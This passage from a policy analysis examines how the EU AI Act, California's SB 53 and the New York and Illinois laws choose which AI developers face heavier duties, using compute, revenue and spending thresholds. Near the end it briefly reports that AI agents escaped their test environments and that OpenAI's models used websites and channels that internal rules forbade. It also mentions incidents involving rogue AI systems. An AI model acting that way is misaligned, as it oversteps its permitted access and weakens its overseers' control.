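An intervention that made 90% of the developers safe would score very well on the simulation's measure and cut the average number of catastrophes by 90%. But 100 unsafe developers would remain, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be 63%. Most of the reduction in that chance comes from making those last 100 developers safe.

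This counts against a policy that concentrates on hubs. Its effect in the early race soon levelled off, so it does least where each further conversion matters most. The policy could still be very valuable, since going from 100 unsafe developers to 10 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 63% to 10%. But the remaining risk can build up even when most developers are safe. If each unsafe developer's 1% risk is yearly, ten of them have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe within ten years.

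The risk of catastrophe also depends on how unsafe developers are distributed across runs, which an average doesn't show. With 1,000 developers, an average of 10% unsafe could mean that 100 are unsafe in every run, or that all 1,000 are unsafe in a tenth of the runs and none in the others. If each unsafe developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance is 63% in the first case and about 10% in the second. The second case is plausible, at least in the late race, where a single committed hub made everyone safe in most runs.

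All of this arithmetic assumes that the developers' risks are independent. Imitation makes that less likely, because companies that copy one another's methods may share the same flaw. In the extreme case, either every unsafe developer causes a catastrophe or none does, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% whether there are 100 of them or 10. Reducing their number would not lower that chance unless none remained.

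The assumption that all developers are equally dangerous is even more doubtful, and dropping it can restore the case for concentrated duties. If five large developers each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and 95 small ones each had a 0.01% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. Making only the five large developers perfectly safe would bring it below 1%, even if no small developer followed their example.

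If one of the 95 acquires a model as dangerous as those of the large five without becoming more careful, the chance goes back up to about 11%. A law that selected developers only by their influence might well miss that developer.

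## Influence measured by training compute: the EU's systemic-risk rules

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for model developers on those that make general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model normally enters that category because of the compute used to train it. Training compute is at best an indirect sign of influence, since the more capable models it produces tend to attract more users. It is a better sign of danger, so the EU's criterion suits the version of premise 2 in which a law has to find every dangerous developer.

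### How a model enters the tier

A model must first be general-purpose, meaning roughly that it can do a wide range of tasks competently and that other companies can build it into their products. Developers would struggle to apply that definition to their models, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

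The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is about what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission first proposed a figure ten times lower, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Compute alone doesn't determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess doesn't qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model may qualify below 10^23.

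When the guidelines came out in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that passed this first test and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats training compute as evidence of these capabilities. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, but the developer can dispute that presumption.

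Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the compute threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The second condition matters more in practice because developers plan large training runs well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the compute before the main run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the total, because later training can push the model over.

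When it notifies the European Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The developer must carry out the tier's duties while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

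The Commission can also designate a model below the training-compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Its criteria include the number of users, how easily the model scales and which tools the model can use, as the European Commission explained in 2024. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but only if it gives new reasons.

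Designation matters because the notification rule has a gap. A model with high-impact capabilities legally belongs in the tier however little compute was used to train it. But on the Commission's reading, a developer currently has to notify it only if a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or if the developer heavily modifies a model already in the tier. A developer that reached the frontier with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have no duty to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model on its own.

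Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. Without a list, outsiders have to estimate training compute themselves to work out which developers the heavier rules cover.

### What the tier adds

Every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. AI Act Documents' *Article 55* sets out four further duties for developers of systemic-risk models:

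- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattack.

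The duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission considers to start with the main training run. Any later work by the same developer on the model is part of the same lifecycle, so a developer cannot reset the compute count by giving an update a new name.

A developer can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to this tier, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer that doesn't sign the code must show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

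Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some duties if their models fall below the systemic-risk tier. They need not write the technical documentation or prepare information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. In the systemic-risk tier, open-source developers have the same duties as other developers.

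The exemption is also narrower than the word "open" suggests. The developer must publish the model's parameters and license the model so that people can freely use, change and redistribute it. A model would not qualify if its licence limited it to research or required extra permission once a product had a certain number of users.

### Modified models

Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Act uses "provider" for whoever puts a model on the market under its own name. The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

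Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that compute, or 10^25 FLOP. Because the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company takes on the duties in Article 55. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

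The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large. Heim and Koessler (2024) reported in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main training run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. A company that removed a model's safeguards with a little extra training would probably stay far below a third, even though it could have made the model much more dangerous. The Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but the company would have no clear number to tell it so in advance.

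The rule also seems to leave a small gap near the threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company added only 31% of the original compute, so it does not count as a provider under the indicative test, and the first company never trained a model above 10^25.

### Estimating training compute

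The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

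The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter to process each token, so it counts all of them. Other models use only some of their parameters for each token, and counting only those active parameters gives a better estimate of training compute.

Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that mistakenly counted all 400 billion parameters would get 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the threshold.

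Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission's example uses Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

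A developer may use either method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move the model at 4.8 × 10^24 past the 10^25 threshold, but a model reported at 9 × 10^24 could actually be at 1.1 × 10^25.

The choice of which computation to count can matter more than measurement error. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before release. This includes fine-tuning and generating private training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments that only taught the researchers something.

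When a developer distills a model by training it on the outputs of a "parent" model, the Commission also leaves out the compute used to train the parent. Suppose a parent with 500 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, and the 40-billion-parameter model trains on them. Generating the text takes 10^24 FLOP and training on it takes 2.4 × 10^23, so the new model's counted total is about 1.2 × 10^24, even if training the parent took a hundred times that.

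### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the most careful case for a compute threshold. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. But they argue that a regulator needs an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely, and that the better measures are too hard to use at that stage.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own plans, months before release. A regulator could instead start with the results of capability tests, but these require a finished model, and a good evaluation takes time and expertise. The number of users is easier to count, but only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened.

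A compute threshold is also hard to evade. A developer that trains with less compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wants. And the companies that rent out chips can check how much compute a customer has used without learning the details of its methods.

Outsiders without such access do less well. Epoch was unsure about 126 of the 327 models it placed at or possibly above the 10^23 threshold. External verification therefore depends on cooperation from developers or their suppliers, and a regulator relying only on public information would miss some models above the threshold or pursue some that fall below it.

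Heim and Koessler's last main argument is that a high threshold automatically spares small firms because compute is expensive. How well this works depends on prices. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the 5.6 million chip-hours for a model at 10^25 FLOP would cost about $11 million. A university group or a ten-person start-up on a small budget could not afford that, but a start-up with wealthy investors could. The real cost would be higher, since this figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

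These are reasonable arguments for premise 2, but they support using compute to identify developers, not to decide what those developers must do. Heim and Koessler say that compute should not by itself determine which precautions a developer must ultimately take, and that any precautions a threshold triggers should be removable if they prove unnecessary.

They thought the EU's law mostly fitted this advice. That seems right, except that crossing the compute threshold triggers all of Article 55 at once, including cybersecurity and risk reduction, not just a duty to send information. But much of Article 55 requires developers to find out how dangerous their model is, and a developer that finds little risk should have little to reduce.

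### Capability that the count misses

The argument for using compute relies on scaling laws, which describe how a model's predictions improve regularly as developers increase training compute. Those laws described the main training run, or pre-training, but developers now get much of a model's ability in other ways.

One method used after pre-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued that regulators should ignore compute used after pre-training, partly because there was so little of it. That argument is weaker now that developers put more of their effort into this stage, so the EU's broader count looks like the better choice.

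But counting that compute doesn't solve the whole problem, because some of it increases capability far more than the scaling laws would predict. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On those figures, the model at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below the legal threshold but could perform like one trained with between 2.4 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above it.

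That model's developer would have to add another 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to cross the threshold. Generating each token takes about 80 billion operations, and training on it takes about 240 billion more. If both count, the developer would need to generate and train on about 16 trillion tokens, nearly as many as in pre-training. The developer could improve the model greatly with much less reinforcement learning.

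Compute spent at use is harder to account for. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about a hundred times as much compute as it would writing 1,000, and may solve problems it otherwise could not. The EU counts compute only up to release, so its total is the same whether the model answers at once or a customer runs it for a week on a single problem.

Compute is only the first filter, and the European Commission can designate models that the threshold misses. This works as long as the Commission finds those models in time. It is less reassuring when developers below the threshold have no duty to notify, because the Commission then loses the early warning that made compute an attractive measure.

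### A fixed line in a moving industry

Even if compute tracked capability perfectly in any one year, a fixed threshold would correspond to greater capability the next year, because researchers find training methods that need less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a dangerous capability that needs 4 × 10^25 FLOP today would need 5 × 10^24 in three years. That is half the EU's threshold, so developers could then build it without notifying anyone.

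Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a model trained with a tenth of the frontier's compute is only about 20 months behind, and a fixed threshold set at a quarter of the largest training run falls below 2% of the largest run two years later. A threshold meant for a few leading developers therefore gradually covers developers far behind them.

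The first of these trends is a reason to lower the threshold, because dangerous abilities require less compute over time, while the second is a reason to raise it. Otherwise, officials will spend their time on ordinary models, and smaller firms will carry duties that legislators designed for the largest ones. Heim and Koessler discuss both and say it is not obvious which way the threshold should move.

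Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on where the danger comes from. If a model becomes dangerous at some absolute level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training a model to that level takes less compute. If the main danger comes from abilities that society has not yet encountered and prepared for, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models use more compute.

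The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the second view better, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. The European Commission says it does not have a fixed level of capability in mind. A developer whose model is barely over 10^25 FLOP can therefore also use the rebuttal procedure to argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, and the Commission has said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. As frontier models grow, more developers should be able to win that argument, which would in effect raise the threshold one model at a time.

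Relying on developers to contest their systemic-risk designation would be slow, because each developer has to gather evidence and comply in the meantime, and the Commission has to judge every case. It also would not cover dangerous models trained with too little compute to reach the threshold.

The more direct remedy is to change the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it, and to add other benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Sara Hooker has warned that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete, as Heim and Koessler note. The power to update the threshold addresses this concern only if the Commission uses it. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

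The Commission has been studying how to classify models, with help from a pool of outside experts coordinated by its Joint Research Centre. One of the six reports described by the JRC (2025) is about training compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. The second pairing is more relevant to premise 1 because it would tie the trigger more closely to influence.

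### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Office's first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers and saw the process from their side, writes that the Office had been very cooperative until then, and that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties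 under Article 55.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, including independent testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Arab48 instead links the figure of more than 30 companies to safety and security.

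If Mondaq is right, those 30 companies were in trouble over duties that apply to every general-purpose model, so the number doesn't show how many developers have systemic-risk models. The Office's early work would also have extended well beyond the leading developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about spreading a few expert officials over too many companies applies to the EU even though its heaviest duties are concentrated.

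The safety questions became more urgent after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of their test environments. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), OpenAI's models had used websites and communication channels that internal rules forbade. *EU-Kommission* also reports that the Commission is building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. It had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

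By mid-October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese firms, and had not named the companies. A request for information does not mean a company has broken the law. If the replies are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

Developers that put a model above the compute threshold on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, so until then a model's release date can matter as much as its training compute in determining whether it must comply.

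## Influence measured by revenue or spending: SB 53 and the laws that followed it

The EU bases a developer's duties on the model, so a start-up and a large company that train similar models have similar duties. California's SB 53 sets a threshold for the company's size as well as one for the model, and New York and Illinois have since adopted the same two thresholds.

### SB 53's two steps

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the hardware assumptions used earlier for the EU's figure, that takes about 56 million chip-hours, or roughly $112 million at $2 per chip-hour. The compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier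 AI Act*.

A frontier developer that also passes the $500 million revenue test is a *large* frontier developer, even if none of that revenue comes from AI.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, goes through the duties one by one. Every frontier developer must:

- publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use;
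- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models;
- respect legal protections for safety staff who report serious dangers.

A large frontier developer must also:

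- write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year;
- summarise its risk assessments for each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

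*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers. In the committee's clause-by-clause account, which is probably the better guide, the duty applies to all frontier developers. On that reading, the revenue threshold mainly determines whether a developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer below the threshold can release a frontier model after publishing little more than a description of the product.

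It is less clear how SB 53 applies when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a bank adds 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning to a model that took 2 × 10^26. The total is above the 10^26 threshold, but the bank itself used only a tenth of that. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article critical of the bill, concludes that the bank has no duties, because the definition covers a person who "has used" enough compute. A reader objected that the law counts the original training run too. The EU's one-third rule is crude, but it gives such a company a numerical threshold to check.

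### How the line moved

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, had the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Critics objected that as computing became cheaper, the bill would cover far more than frontier models. Its sponsors responded by limiting it to models that also cost at least $100 million in compute to train, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount.

SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California needed safety protocols, but he wanted a law informed by evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.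 He then convened the expert group that produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would become a transparency law for the largest AI companies. That version still identified those companies by compute alone. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly audits from 2030 and a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

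The July bill also let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but extending the law's duties to less well-resourced developers, or to those far behind the frontier, would have required a new statute. If such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal for dealing with it.

By September, legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits and removed the Attorney General's power over the definition. According to the committee, these changes responded to opponents' concerns. The Senate approved the final bill 29 to 8, and it became law on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

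The final law imposes fewer duties on some developers than the July version would have, and more on others. The July bill, as amended in committee, placed all its duties on developers with more than $100 million in revenue. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have had every duty, and one with $50 million would have had none. Under the final law, both have only the lighter duties.

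The $500 million revenue threshold is best understood as a test of which developers can bear the heavier duties. Legislators introduced a revenue test to protect start-ups and later raised the threshold to reduce opposition. Nothing in this history suggests that the figure separates dangerous developers from safe ones.

### The yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass any change, whereas in the EU the Commission can amend the compute threshold itself.

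The Department has to consider how simple a definition is, whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can check which companies are covered. It must also follow any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.

Under the Department's instructions, the definition of a large frontier developer is supposed to apply to "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors is well-resourced even if it sells nothing, so the Department could recommend a test of spending or funding without departing from the law's stated aim.

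The Department has not yet published a recommendation. It stopped accepting comments at the end of May 2026, and in August a register of agency reports still showed no filing under the State of California's entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The review will matter more as training runs grow. Singer and Phillips-Robins report that in October 2025 outside analysts estimated that only a few models had passed 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Crowell's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a projection of around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If that projection is roughly right, the compute threshold will exclude fewer and fewer developers, and how concentrated the heavier duties are will depend increasingly on the revenue threshold.

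Bommasani and colleagues see every threshold as an imperfect compromise. A draft of their report, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, called for thresholds that are flexible and "readily updated". In its comments on that draft, the Institute for Law & AI (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025) agreed that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete but defended them as a way to keep a policy narrow. That defence is reasonable for numbers that officials can change quickly, but weaker for SB 53, where every change needs a new statute.

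### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million in compute. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) still describes it that way, but a March 2026 amendment replaced the cost test. New York now defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

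Because the original cost test used a fixed dollar amount, it would have worked like a compute threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so any model above the law's separate compute threshold would also have met the cost test. At $1 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would have fallen outside the law.

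The change from cost to revenue matters most for laboratories funded mainly by investors. New York's original test would have covered a laboratory that spent $150 million on training and had no customers, but the amended law gives it only the lighter duties. Even before the amendment, the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted that California's law might cover more companies overall, partly because it has a separate category for frontier developers that are not large.

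New York's law still differs from California's in some respects. It exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, and a new state office must publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders will be able to see from the list which companies have accepted that they belong in the upper tier.

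Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which uses the same two thresholds. The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers do not need a safety framework until a year later.

Because the three states share definitions, a company has to work out its status only once. The shared definitions may also make the numbers harder to change. If California's legislature acts on the Department's first review, its definitions will differ from those of New York and Illinois until those states amend their own laws.

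### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 53's revenue test is a partial form of entity-based regulation, meaning regulation triggered by properties of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a trigger that doesn't depend on the model at all. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The dollar figure is only an illustration.

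Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the companies at the frontier and their budgets change much more slowly than the models do. In the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They think o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. A trigger based on OpenAI's budget would not have depended on the size of its latest model.

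They also reject triggers based directly on dangerous abilities, at least for now. If regulation applied only after a developer found such an ability, the developer would have a reason not to look for it.

Their other main argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own powerful models. An unvetted new employee could sabotage a company's safety-critical systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons was combined with a weaker model that had that knowledge.

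These examples are mostly about what the duties should cover, not who should have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use a model to identify the company and then regulate the whole company, which they think could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 comes close to this. A large developer's framework must cover internal governance, the company's own use of its models, and the protection of unreleased parameters from outsiders and insiders. But the committee's list of topics does not include protecting a secret training method.

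SB 53 also keeps the main weakness of a compute trigger, because revenue matters only once a developer has passed 10^26 FLOP. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models were below that threshold. Those models would not have brought DeepSeek under the law however much it earned, even though American government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

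A spending trigger would avoid that problem only for developers that spend heavily. It would miss a company that reached the frontier on $300 million a year, and better training methods could make such companies more common. Spending on AI research is also hard to define. If a data centre both trains new models and serves customers, for instance, somebody has to decide how much of its cost counts as research, and a company close to $1 billion could dispute whether it had crossed the threshold.

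### The start-up investors' case for revenue

The venture capital firm a16z invests in start-ups, so it stands to gain from laws that exempt them. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) made the firm's case for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, published about seven weeks before California's committee added a revenue test to SB 53.

Much of their argument is about how hard it is to decide what a model cost. Their example is a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's open models on reasoning from DeepSeek's own larger system. They estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000, the research behind the reasoning data cost millions, and all the related research at both companies cost close to $1 billion. The result of a $100 million cost test would depend on which of these figures it used.

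Revenue is much simpler to measure, because companies already track it. A company with high revenue can also afford lawyers and auditors, while a start-up would have to divert money from building its product. Appenzeller and Perault make a good case that revenue is easier to administer than total development cost. Their case against a plain compute threshold is weaker, because a developer can count its own computing operations even when costs are hard to allocate among several companies.

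They also admit that revenue can be misleading, because training is so expensive that an AI company with substantial sales may have little left for compliance. They therefore suggest very high thresholds and mention a Texas proposal set at $100 billion in revenue. A threshold that high would fully protect start-ups, but it could also exempt a company that only builds frontier models.

None of this shows that low-revenue developers are safe. Out of Control, which argues that SB 53's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size, notes that a frontier model is no safer for having been trained by a lean start-up. If the law's purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, a revenue exemption needs some other justification, such as protecting competition.

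Revenue has some connection with influence. In the simulation, hubs were rich because they had many links, so a revenue test would have identified them quite well. To do the same for real companies, a test would have to count revenue from AI, but SB 53 counts all revenue. Out of Control cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. The compute test keeps nearly all of them outside the law, but because so many companies are this large, company-wide revenue is a poor indicator of a firm's importance in AI.

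### Three hard cases

Three hypothetical companies illustrate where the triggers give different results. The year is 2028, and each company has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, paying $2 per chip-hour.

- A laboratory has raised billions of dollars and sells almost nothing. It spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, and its model cost about $340 million in compute.
- A conglomerate earns $40 billion a year from shops and insurance. It spends $300 million a year on AI research, and its only large model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of about $124 million.
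- A fast-growing firm earned $483 million in 2027 and will earn about $1.9 billion in 2028. It plans to spend $1.2 billion on AI research this year, and its model cost about $225 million in compute.

| | SB 53 (revenue above $500 million) | New York's original test (compute cost above $100 million) | Ball and Ramakrishnan's example (AI research above $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Lighter duties only | Covered | Covered |
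| Conglomerate | Full duties | Covered | Not covered |
| Fast-growing firm | Lighter duties until 2029 | Covered | Covered |

A laboratory with ample funding but little revenue is the most serious problem for a revenue test. It can easily afford to write a safety framework, and its model could be as dangerous as any on the market. The test would count the revenue of any larger company affiliated with the laboratory, but an independent laboratory could operate for years without reaching the upper tier.

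The conglomerate can also afford the full duties, and they may be worthwhile if its model is dangerous. But few AI developers are likely to copy an insurer's first large model, so the company is a poor target for a law that relies on influence. It would also have had no duties if it had trained the model with a tenth less compute.

A test based on last year's revenue can lag well behind a fast-growing firm. Suppose a firm's revenue is $20 million in January 2027 and grows by 12% a month. Its total for 2027 is just under $500 million, so it keeps its lighter duties throughout 2028. The heavier duties start in January 2029, when it is earning about $300 million a month. A test based on the latest twelve months would have covered it by the end of January 2028, eleven months earlier. The lag also applies when revenue falls. A developer that drops below $500 million leaves the upper tier the following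 year, even if millions of people still use its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording reduces the lag because it counts planned spending. Anthropic's draft federal bill deals with the other two cases by measuring size by either AI revenue or AI research spending. The bill would cover the laboratory because its research budget is above $1 billion, and leave out the conglomerate unless it sold a lot of AI. This test looks better than one based on revenue alone, but it would still miss a capable laboratory with few sales and a budget of $400 million.

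### Proposals to change who is covered

No federal law has replaced the states' thresholds. California Governor Newsom accused the federal government of failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI in a press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026). He is a political opponent of President Trump, so the wording is partisan.

California's own rules may change sooner. After a series of incidents involving rogue AI systems, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations he released in November include baseline standards that the state would set for all AI companies. Some of the others are narrower. For example, only developers of large AI systems would have to show that they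 can shut down their models in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. If the legislature adopts a common minimum for everyone and keeps heavier duties for a few, the law will still fit the view that leading developers should have the heaviest obligations, but no longer the view that regulating them alone is enough.

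## Whether the thresholds pick out the influential developers

A hub in the simulation is influential because of its links to other developers, but none of the triggers described so far is based on links. SB 53 uses training compute and revenue, and the EU's usual trigger uses training compute alone. If a law is meant to work through influence, premise 2 holds only if these measures pick out the same companies that a count of links would.

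Reach is the legal idea closest to a link. It means how many users, businesses or other models depend on a developer's models. European law already uses it, though mostly for other technologies.

### Reach in European law

The AI Act mentions reach in its definition of systemic risk. As the European Commission quotes it, such a risk is specific to models with high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to such things as public health, security and fundamental rights.

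Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider before it designates a model below the compute threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the cost and energy use of training, test results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can also consider the number of registered end users, but the Annex gives no figure for them.

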